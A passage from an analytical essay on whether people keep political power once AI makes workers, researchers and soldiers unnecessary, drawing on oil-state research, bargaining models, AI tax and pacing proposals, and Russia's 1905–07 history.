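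Redwine says organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, but workers have since begun to organise again, mostly over AI. They often don't know what operations they could stop. A strike by software staff at *The New York Times* around the 2024 election was well organised but didn't disrupt the paper's operations. Automated systems can run for days without the people who built them, so an AI company's customers might also not notice a walkout at first. Tan and Redwine think workers should look for leverage by confronting managers over specific grievances, long before anyone mentions a union.

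Their account fits ordinary programmers better than it fits the few researchers AI companies still compete to hire. But those researchers are also helping to automate their own work. On the rough estimates given earlier, they will lose most of their power to delay AI at least five years before electricians do.

Dockers are harder to compare with AI researchers, because a few ports outside the United States already run largely automated terminals. American dockers keep their leverage partly because their contract bans full automation. AI researchers have no such contract, though for now they may be better placed than almost anyone to demand one.

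Rulers will probably need soldiers for longer than AI companies need researchers, but many soldiers could lose their leverage once a small loyal force is enough. AI companies could similarly keep only the researchers they trust.

Researchers may still be able to disclose wrongdoing after they can no longer delay a model, because one person with evidence can alert the public. But a company that needs five researchers instead of five thousand can choose them carefully and watch them closely.

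## Could people keep a share of power without being needed?

People could probably keep a share of power for some time after losing their leverage, at least in countries that are already democracies. Oil states are the closest test of this, although they still need police and soldiers. Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power, but it has not usually destroyed established democracies.

### Elections in a state that runs itself

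Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that people's rights depend on their being needed, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments roughly serve their people because people can vote and because the state needs their cooperation. They suspect that this need matters more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because every state has had it.

In the milder future they describe, people still vote, crime falls and public services improve. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until neither voters nor politicians understand decisions well enough to challenge them. A government also loses less by taking away a civil liberty when the people who lose it contribute little. Governments would automate anyway, to keep up with rival states and because AI officials would be cheaper and would not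 build power bases of their own.

This argument about incentives combines two separate claims. The first is that AI could make government too complicated for voters to supervise, even if rulers still needed everyone. The second is that governments may stop listening to people they don't need, and Kulveit and colleagues cite states that depend on oil revenue as evidence.

### How oil money replaces taxpayers

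Political scientists use the term *rentier state* for a country whose government gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, with little work from its own people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, draws on studies of such countries to explain how oil might keep a government from becoming democratic:

1. Oil pays the government directly and employs few people.
2. The government can therefore tax people lightly or not at all, and they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money.
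3. It can also spend heavily on jobs and favours, which makes people less inclined to press for change.
4. It can use its money to stop independent business groups and other associations from forming, so that few people are organised enough to make demands.
5. If people make demands anyway, it can afford more police and soldiers.

AI could start a similar process by shrinking the income that governments get from taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise this way, as a share of national output:

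(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of output when workers get 60% of income, and about 9% when they get 10%. In the second case, the government has to find most of its money elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, which cloud companies would help collect. The revenue could keep schools and hospitals open. But the government would then depend for money on a few companies instead of millions of workers, and those companies would be the taxpayers best placed to demand a say in government.

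### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each country's score five years earlier. On his estimates, a country as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score, which fits the rentier explanation because they employ many more people and the money goes mostly to private producers.

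Ross's evidence for the individual steps is weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes became more democratic, but taking taxes into account reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the oil effect and military spending for about 6%. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect once he allowed for lasting differences between countries. Something else about oil states, such as their history, might therefore explain why they are less democratic.

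Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to follow countries over time and found no evidence that oil made them less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil had begun to matter around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

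Countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without much oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross defined oil producers as countries with at least $500 of oil income per person, the gap was fivefold. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but the rest of the world had democratized much faster.

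The timing supports the rentier explanation, because many of these countries already produced oil before 1980 and what mainly changed was who received the money. However, Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalization caused the difference. Their estimate of the effect also depends on when they assume it began. For a rise in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation), they estimate that democracy falls over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

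Rulers who can live without people's taxes seem less likely to *start* sharing power, but there is much less evidence that they *stop* sharing it, and the argument about AI depends on that second claim. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, similarly report no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

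### Norway, Kuwait and the order of events

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when oil companies found its first large field in 1969. Norway saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and its elections continued as before.

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on merchants for money. In 1938 leading merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Oil exports began in 1946. According to a study by the political scientist Jill Crystal, oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwait elected a parliament in 1963, but its rulers suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

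Kuwait's parliament returned in 1992, after Iraq had invaded and driven the ruling family into exile. The family needed Kuwaitis' support and promised to restore the constitution. The United States also wanted elections, but the timing suggests that even a ruler with plenty of oil may share power when he suddenly needs his people.

The contrast with Norway suggests that institutions matter most if they exist before the oil money arrives. But Norway gets only about 30% of its public revenue from oil, so its government has always needed taxpayers.

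Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested the importance of earlier institutions in 12 countries. They compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path but made no comparable oil discoveries. After discoveries peaked, democracy was on average 8% lower than in the comparison group. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and likewise found that oil appears to harm democracy if the analysis ignores the democratic institutions countries already had.

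Established democratic institutions do not guarantee that people will keep a share of power. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades after 1958, then became a dictatorship under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

Guyana is the newest test. ExxonMobil found huge deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. After the 2020 election, officials announced altered results that would have kept President David Granger in office, and he took five months to concede. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes the crisis to winner-takes-all elections in an ethnically divided country and the main parties' weak commitment to democracy, not to oil. Guyana had similar crises long before the discovery, so this explanation of 2020 is convincing. But commercial production began only in 2019, and oil money may still change how hard Guyana's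 politicians fight to keep office.

### Pensioners and other voters without jobs

Millions of people already vote without doing paid work. Nearly 30% of Japan's population is over 65, and no major party there wants to take away older people's votes. Pensioners cannot strike, but they can gain a lot from elections. In 2010 Britain's government promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%.

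The right to vote has also come to depend less on supporting oneself. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief, the public support of the time, from voting. Today people can live entirely on benefits without losing any political rights.

But people who are still needed may be protecting pensioners. Workers have parents and expect to retire one day, so a government that took the vote from pensioners would anger people who can shut the country down. This explains why pensioners are safe, though not why governments sometimes treat them better than workers.

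Pensioners show that an individual can keep political rights without being useful to the state, but anyone who expects the same for a whole population has to explain who would defend those rights once no voter could stop anything important.

### Voting rights after conscription

Ingesson and colleagues found that wartime conscription helped men win the vote. In several countries, voting rights survived or expanded after conscription ended, which suggests that people can keep the vote when the army no longer needs them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds have kept the vote. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and lowered its voting age to 18 nine years later.

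These cases show that a right can outlast the need that helped win it, in America's case by half a century. But the conscripts' replacements were also human and could refuse orders, and the young people who no longer had to serve still went to work.

The end of conscription shows that a group can lose one source of leverage and keep its vote. It isn't evidence about what would happen with a fully automated army, because nobody has yet seen a whole population lose all its sources of leverage.

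### Officials and judges who believe in the rules

Most officials obey the constitution without working out each time whether doing so benefits them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and 190 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after his announcement. The following April all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him, and he left office although the court had no troops of its own.

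No general strike forced this outcome. Habit and conviction seem to explain much of it, so democracy is supported by more than the public's leverage. But the soldiers and officials mattered because Yoon needed them to carry out his orders.

Replacing those people with AI systems would also remove the influence of their convictions. An AI official might follow the law more faithfully than a human one, but only if whoever controlled its training wanted that. Kulveit and colleagues also expect courts to rely more on AI to interpret the law, which could make rulings harder for citizens to understand or contest.

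The controllers might believe in democracy and hold elections that nobody could force them to hold, and this could work well for a while. But if each new leader had a 90% chance of respecting elections, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the first seven would not. Norms are good evidence that people won't lose their rights as soon as they lose their leverage, but weak evidence that those rights will last for generations.

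### Rivals looking for supporters

Rivalry between parties helped extend the vote to more people in nineteenth-century Britain, and competition between AI companies or government factions might also protect people's right to vote. A losing faction could offer the public more say in return for support, and its rivals might have to match the offer.

Public support has to be useful for this to work. Today supporters can vote a party into office, give it money or persuade a brother in the army to hold back. If controllers could ignore an election result, a rival would gain more from another data centre than from another million supporters.

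Competition among elites may prevent one-man rule without giving the public a share of power, because rivals might share it only with each other. After Venice restricted membership of its Great Council in 1297, a few hundred noble families controlled the republic for most of the next five centuries. They elected its head of state, the doge, and shared out the offices, while almost everyone else had no vote.

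Elections could still survive if rivals preferred them to fighting and none dared to be the first to cancel one. This is a real possibility, particularly where elections already exist. But it would last only while the rivals remained fairly evenly matched, and anyone who relies on elite competition has to explain why the rivals would keep asking the whole public instead of a smaller group.

### Does abundance make sharing cheap?

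If AI makes a country enormously rich, even slightly generous controllers might give everyone a good life, because it could take only a small share of the country's output. For example, if a comfortable income for the whole population cost 40 units a year, it would take 40% of an economy that produces 100 units, but only 0.4% of one that produces 10,000.

A say in government does not become cheaper in the same way, because voters could choose how much to take. A 50% tax, for example, would cost the controllers 50 units in the poorer economy and 5,000 in the richer one. The richer the economy, the more the controllers would save by offering people an income instead of a vote.

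A controller who only wanted a comfortable life might accept losing half of such a fortune, but one who wanted to stay ahead of a rival or decide how society develops would mind a great deal.

People might not even be sure of an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities could become unaffordable even as the economy grows rapidly. The cost of 40 units would then rise too.

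Oil states with similar wealth have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

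Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers fund welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. In the early 1970s, Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. Omanis got clinics and schools, but not the power to replace him. If Eibl and Hertog are right, the sultan provided these services partly because he had reason to fear his people, and automated enforcement could remove that reason.

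Abundance is thus a fairly good reason to hope that people will not be poor, especially if some of those in control are generous, but it does not show that people will keep a say.

### Evidence that could arrive before full automation

Both sides expect most democracies to survive while people are still needed, so a few more years of normal elections would be weak evidence for either side. The most useful evidence would come from places where governments stop needing some people early.

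Public finances could provide some evidence. In 2023 Ireland got about 27% of its tax revenue from corporation tax, and ten companies paid roughly half of that. Irish democracy shows no sign of weakening, but the government still relies heavily on taxing workers and shoppers. If a country came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Kuwait relies on oil and still had free elections 20 years later, that would be strong evidence that democracy can survive without depending on voters' taxes. If several such governments began to postpone elections or ignore their courts, and similar countries without AI revenue did not, the comparison with rentier states would look much stronger.

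Researchers could also compare districts where AI has replaced many workers with districts where it has not, after adjusting for income. If politicians paid less attention to voters in the automated districts, this would suggest that votes bring less influence without economic leverage. Past job losses give some reason to doubt that politicians would neglect these voters. American towns that lost their factories to foreign competition later got tariffs and much attention from presidential candidates, partly because many were in closely contested states.

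Police automation would be harder to study, because governments that already plan to restrict protest may be the first to buy the machines. Researchers would need to find police forces that automated for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of recruits, and check whether their governments then banned more protests or ignored more court rulings.

The clearest evidence that people can gain power without being needed would be a rich autocracy that gave its people free elections during a boom, with no unrest, war or foreign pressure to explain it. One case could be a fluke, but several would seriously weaken the claim that rulers share power only when they have to.

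## Must a deal be struck before automation is complete?

People who already have the vote may keep it for some time after losing their leverage. But anyone who wants a new say, for example over how companies build and release AI, has to win it from controllers who would rather not give it and will need other people less each year. A new deal therefore probably has to come before automation is complete. It may have to come well before, because a group that expects to be weak soon can't rely on promises about how others will treat it later.

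### Why a weakening side may want a confrontation now

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. One of his answers is that a country growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. Its declining neighbour may attack while it still has a chance, even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in ten years' time. Germany in 1914 is a common example, since its generals expected Russia to become too strong for them within a few years. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that bargaining can break down this way in many settings if power shifts far and fast enough.

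The same reasoning applies to workers whom machines are about to replace. In an invented example, workers and controllers divide 1 unit of output each year. Both sides value each year's output 90% as much as the previous year's, so β = 0.9. They can settle peacefully, or the workers can force a decisive confrontation, such as a general strike, that fixes how the two sides divide output from then on. The workers would win a share p = 0.6, and the damage would cost each side c = 0.1 a year. For the workers, a confrontation is worth

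(p − c)/(1 − β) = (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5

If they settle, the controllers can give them at most the whole of this year's output, which is 1. From next year on, the workers can expect only what a confrontation would win them then, when their strength will be p′. Settling is therefore worth at most

1 + β(p′ − c)/(1 − β)

If machines are about to cut the workers' strength to p′ = 0.1, settling is worth at most 1 to them, so they would do better to strike even if the controllers offered everything produced this year. If p′ is 0.55, settling is worth up to 5.05, slightly more than a confrontation, so a deal is possible. In this example, no deal is possible if the workers' strength falls by more than about 0.056 in a single year.

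The controllers lose from a confrontation too. They would keep 0.3 a year, worth 3 in total, so the two sides together would lose 2 of the 10 units they could have shared.

### Gradual decline and binding terms

Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote, this model can describe leverage that shrinks a little every year. Suppose the workers' strength falls by 0.05 a year, from 0.6 to 0.1 over ten years. The controllers can avoid a confrontation by paying them 0.95 in the first year, 0.90 in the second and so on, down to 0.50 in the tenth and nothing after that. The payments are worth 5 in total to the workers, as much as a confrontation, so they never have a reason to strike.

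Gradual decline makes peace easier to keep, but it doesn't protect the workers' share. They would have a prosperous decade and then live on whatever the controllers chose to give them. Each year's bargain would look generous at the time, and the workers would not be making a mistake by accepting it, because they value income ten years away only about a third as much as income now, though their children might prefer different terms.

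Binding terms would help whether workers lost their power suddenly or gradually. If the people who control the AI could guarantee workers a permanent share, the range of terms that both sides would prefer to a confrontation would depend on how strong the workers were when they made the deal.

| Workers' strength at the time of the deal | Lowest permanent share they should accept | Highest share the controllers should grant |
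|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

A deal is still possible in the last row, because the controllers would give something up to avoid trouble, but the workers could no longer insist on anything.

When the decline is sudden, the controllers also want a way to make binding promises, because the workers will strike without one. The controllers could offer the workers more than a year's output by giving them something lasting, such as company shares or board seats, as long as the workers could keep it.

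The model's weakest assumption is that a confrontation settles matters for good. American dockers, who have more leverage than almost any other workers, won a contract that expires after six years. If controllers can undo a strike's results once the machines arrive, the workers gain little by striking instead of taking the money. The model also assumes, unrealistically for people facing AI, that the workers are one group that knows exactly how fast it is weakening.

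### Why controllers may stall

Controllers can gain a lot from a year of talks without refusing anything. Suppose that binding terms are possible and the workers' strength is falling by 0.05 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal today would give the workers a permanent share of at least 0.5, worth 5. If they instead work for half of the output during a year of talks and then settle for 0.45, they get 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.55. The controllers gain the other 0.45, nearly half a year's output.

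Stalling is hard to prove, because a pilot scheme or an expert commission may be a sensible way to learn more. Hyundai's promise to discuss employment could be sincere and still leave its union weaker by the time the talks end. The American dockers' union dealt with this by suspending its strike only until a fixed date, and a week before that date employers agreed to limit automation. Workers who agree to wait without a deadline should at least ask for compensation. In the example, they would need 0.95 of this year's output to lose nothing by waiting.

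Governments can also lose time without anyone intending it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and notes that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Many laws take longer than that to draft, pass and put into practice.

Controllers know more than workers about how soon the machines will be ready. Another of Fearon's explanations for war is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. An employer in wage talks, for example, might well play down how close its robots are to being ready. AI companies have mostly done the opposite in public, perhaps partly because investors like to hear that automation is close. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate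 half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

### Why the public may organise too late

By the time the essay appeared, such warnings had led few Americans to demand much. In a Fox News poll that let people name any issue as the most important, at most 1% named AI. State legislators had introduced bills on AI and work, but most dealt with how employers monitor staff or use AI to hire and fire, and none included plans for mass unemployment.

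*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. The threshold is admittedly a guess, based on estimates that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote. But a rise of that size could affect far more voters than those it put out of work, because people also react when their neighbours lose their jobs or their adult children can't find work.

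Two percentage points would be about 3.4 million Americans. If they lost their jobs next year, nearly everyone else would still be at work and soldiers would still be human, so the public would be angry while it still had most of its leverage.

The timing would be much worse if job losses came late. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. By then, on the rough estimates given earlier, controllers might be able to do without most AI researchers, and a small loyal group might be able to read everyone's messages.

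In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on democracy and AI, Fisher (2025) tells a fictional story in which people lose leverage without losing their jobs. An AI company no longer needs its researchers but keeps them on, because dismissing them would alarm the public and create whistleblowers. It has each of them review only a narrow part of the system. When the government demands a model that never refuses a general's orders, only a handful of people have to agree, and nobody else hears about it. This loss of leverage would not show up in unemployment figures. Fisher wrote that some AI companies were already restricting, for security reasons, which technical staff could use their newest systems, so an employee who lost access might not find it suspicious.

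Elections may also be too infrequent. Fisher points out that if AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year presidency would be like a 40-year one. Voters who noticed the problem a year after an election might have no leverage left by the next one.

### Which deadline comes first

The estimates in earlier sections suggest the order in which controllers will stop depending on different groups, and that order is more reliable than the dates.

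| Group | When its leverage probably ends | How visible the change would be |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff | 2–5 years | Hardly at all, if companies keep them on |
| Office workers | 3–10 years | Very, through layoffs and hiring freezes |
| Enforcers | 1–5 years for surveillance, 10–20 for policing | Partly, if governments disclose what they buy |
| Transport, chip and power workers | 5–20 years | Very, since robots would work in plain sight |

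These deadlines affect one another. Surveillance could weaken electricians long before robots do, because people who can't organise in secret have little leverage even if nobody can replace them. A group's deadline may therefore come years before machines can do its work. South Africa is a partial counterexample. Its workers won the vote although the police and army stayed loyal, but their unions had already grown strong by then.

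The order in which groups become replaceable suggests what to ask for first. AI staff could demand that outside inspectors test new models for secret loyalties while companies still need people who might refuse to build them. Voters could press for limits on surveillance and automated forces while most officers are still humans who can have doubts. Taxes on AI can probably wait longer, because power workers and dockers will be able to support that demand for many years, but the people who control AI will fight the taxes harder as their profits grow.

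People are likely to get angry in a different order. Most would notice office layoffs long before they noticed a change in who could inspect a model, and would probably ask for jobs and money first.

### Should people make deals now or wait for a backlash?

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI and argue that governments should pass it before they lose all incentive to do so. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged customers for a model's output. Legislators have a reason to vote for such a tax today because they still depend on workers' taxes and cooperation.

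History gives some support for acting before the damage is obvious. Irwin and colleagues note that British wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. They blame the stagnation on the weak bargaining power of workers such as the hand-weavers whom power looms displaced. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, politics took most of a century to adjust to industrialization. British workers could organise late because factories, mines and armies still needed them, which may not be true of workers who wait until AI can replace them.

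Fisher argues more broadly that today's laws work partly because employees can quit, officials can refuse orders and whistleblowers can go to the press. Lawmakers wrote those laws for a society in which people do these things. If AI replaces these people, the same laws will restrain leaders less. Fisher therefore wants new checks in place before that happens, because societies have usually improved their institutions by trial and error and may not get a second try at this transition.

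*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* is the most developed case against early deals, although its target is narrower than its conclusion. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund and a robot tax. Anthropic had floated similar funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. The essay gives three reasons why such offers will fail:

- Social contracts usually come out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and populists such as Huey Long threatened something more radical.
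- Companies that cause the disruption lack the legitimacy to write the terms, and the people affected have not yet organised to negotiate or enforce them.
- If mass unemployment does come, voters will demand far more than a shorter week, for example bans on AI in whole industries or a rule that employers need workers' consent to automate.

The first reason is weaker than it seems. Bismarck's welfare state has outlasted several constitutions, even though the workers' movement that worried him didn't write its terms. People may well accept what AI companies offer. That would be a problem for anyone who wants power sharing, because the companies' proposals are mostly about money and working hours.

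A stronger objection to an early deal is that there is no coalition to back it. In the bargaining example, workers win a permanent share because they can threaten to act together. Most people whom AI may affect have no organisation that could make such a threat today, and a law passed without such an organisation may have few defenders when companies try to get it repealed. This is a good reason to build unions and alliances first, but a weaker reason to wait for mass unemployment, since some groups are already organised and will soon lose their bargaining power.

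The essay proposes a remedy that is partly an early deal. AI companies would publish data on how people use AI and whom it displaces, and would commit now to share profits if measured unemployment passes a set level. This commitment fits the bargaining model well because people would agree to the terms while their bargaining position was strong, and the terms would take effect after it weakened. Companies that sincerely doubt AI will destroy jobs would expect to give up little by agreeing, so a refusal would be evidence of whether their doubts are sincere.

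However, unemployment is the wrong trigger for giving people a say in decisions, because they can lose their leverage while keeping their jobs. A better trigger might be the share of a company's research that AI leads. For example, outside inspectors could automatically gain the right to examine new models once that share passed 50%. Anthropic already estimates this share, but partly from its own model's ratings, so someone else would have to measure it.

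### The risk of fixing bad terms

An early deal could lock in a mistake. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that educated people in the 1960s were certain that overpopulation would be the defining problem of their time. Anyone who had written permanent policy on that basis would have regretted it. Forecasts about AI differ so widely that some of today's confident proposals will probably look just as misguided.

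A small detail of the token tax could become important. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods or services, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. If companies mostly use AI to replace their own staff, that exemption could leave much of the automated economy untaxed, and the companies that benefit might by then be too powerful to overrule.

Weak early terms can also become the starting point for later negotiations. In October 2026, a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026)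 objected that circulating such a template signalled that Anthropic would accept a bad compromise. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly proposing a speed limit on AI research, so a law based on the draft would have been out of date within two months, at least in Anthropic's view.

Making early terms easy to strengthen and hard to weaken would reduce this risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. A law that stopped states from going further would be a poor deal even if its first requirements were strict, because people would have given up their best way of improving it.

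It also seems safer to settle early who decides than how much anyone gets. Nobody knows what a fair income would be in an economy that doesn't exist yet, but a right to inspect models or vote on a board would remain useful under many forecasts. The West Coast dockers of 1960, by contrast, traded control for money.

### Slowing AI to lengthen the window

If leverage is disappearing too quickly, people could try to slow the technology as well as hurry the negotiations. In the bargaining example, slowing the technology means the workers' strength falls by less each year, which leaves more time to organise and makes a peaceful settlement easier.

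*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower AI progress, mainly so that safety research could keep up. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and added that society needs time to deliberate on how to use it. Two extra years would double the shortest estimate of how long AI staff will keep their leverage.

Amodei's concrete proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is much smaller. It sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The principle that matters most for the bargaining window is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

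Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public weeks before.

Two forecasts suggest how little time this would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model predicts the following median delays if companies apply each waiting period to every new model:

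| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also forecast short delays to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

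An extra two months would add 3–8% to the two to five years that AI staff may have left. That might be enough to finish a negotiation that was nearly done, but not to build a movement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, but thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85.

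Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he thinks making AI safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause would give workers in a democracy more time to bargain, but they would gain little from it if a foreign dictatorship then dictated terms to their government.

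Some critics object more to who controls the speed than to the speed itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. A voluntary slowdown has the same weakness as any other promise from a controller, and Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.

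Even a compulsory version faces opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability might make companies more careful about accidents, but it would do little to protect people's leverage, because nobody can sue a company for making their strike less effective.

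A longer waiting period could bring public awareness and leverage closer together, an advantage its critics overlook. The waiting period restricts companies from using a new model for AI research, but not from selling it. Businesses would keep adopting AI and people would keep noticing its effects, while controllers would need researchers for longer. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest speeding up job losses, but a longer wait would not require that.

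But a speed limit that gives researchers more time could also weaken their leverage, which depends largely on competition between companies. If the law held every company to the same pace, a walkout would do each of them less harm. Researchers would do better to bargain for inspection rights before such a limit takes effect, or to have those rights written into the same law.

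## What could keep a deal in force after the leverage is gone?

Writing a right into law is not enough to keep it in force. Russians after 1905 and Black Americans after Reconstruction lost voting rights that the law still guaranteed, because nobody was both able and willing to punish the people who took them away. A deal with the people who control AI would need some way to punish them for breaking it, even after they no longer need workers or soldiers. Citizens might be able to do this by withholding computing power, and AI systems might do it by refusing illegal orders. But both depend on who controls the chips and the training of the AI systems.

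### Russia's general strike and the law of June 1907

In October 1905 a railway strike grew into a general strike that stopped most of Russia's trains and factories. Much of the army was still in Manchuria after losing a war with Japan. The tsar, Nicholas II, considered a military dictatorship, but the relative he wanted to lead it refused. On 30 October Nicholas issued the October Manifesto, which promised civil liberties and an elected parliament, the Duma, that could veto new laws.

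The pressure on Nicholas II faded within months. Many liberals accepted his October 1905 manifesto and stopped supporting the strikers. In December the government arrested the leaders of the workers' council in St Petersburg and shelled a rebellious district of Moscow. Soldiers came home from Manchuria, and although many units had mutinied in late 1905, most of the army obeyed orders. In April 1906 foreign banks, mostly French, lent the government 2.25 billion francs, so it could pay its bills without the Duma's help. Factory inspectors counted about 2.9 million strikers in 1905, 1.1 million in 1906 and 740,000 in 1907.

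The tsar dissolved the first Duma in July 1906. About 200 of its members urged Russians to refuse to pay taxes or serve in the army, but few complied. On 16 June 1907 he dissolved the second Duma and issued a new electoral law, although his own Fundamental Laws barred him from changing the electoral law without parliament. Voters chose electors, who chose the deputies. The new law cut the peasants' share of the electors from about 42% to 22% and gave landowners about half, but no general strike followed.

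The broader franchise had lasted less than 20 months, far short of the roughly 18 years that made a fragile vote worth accepting in the earlier example. The Duma survived until 1917, probably because a parliament full of landowners gave the tsar much less trouble.

### Black men's votes in the American South

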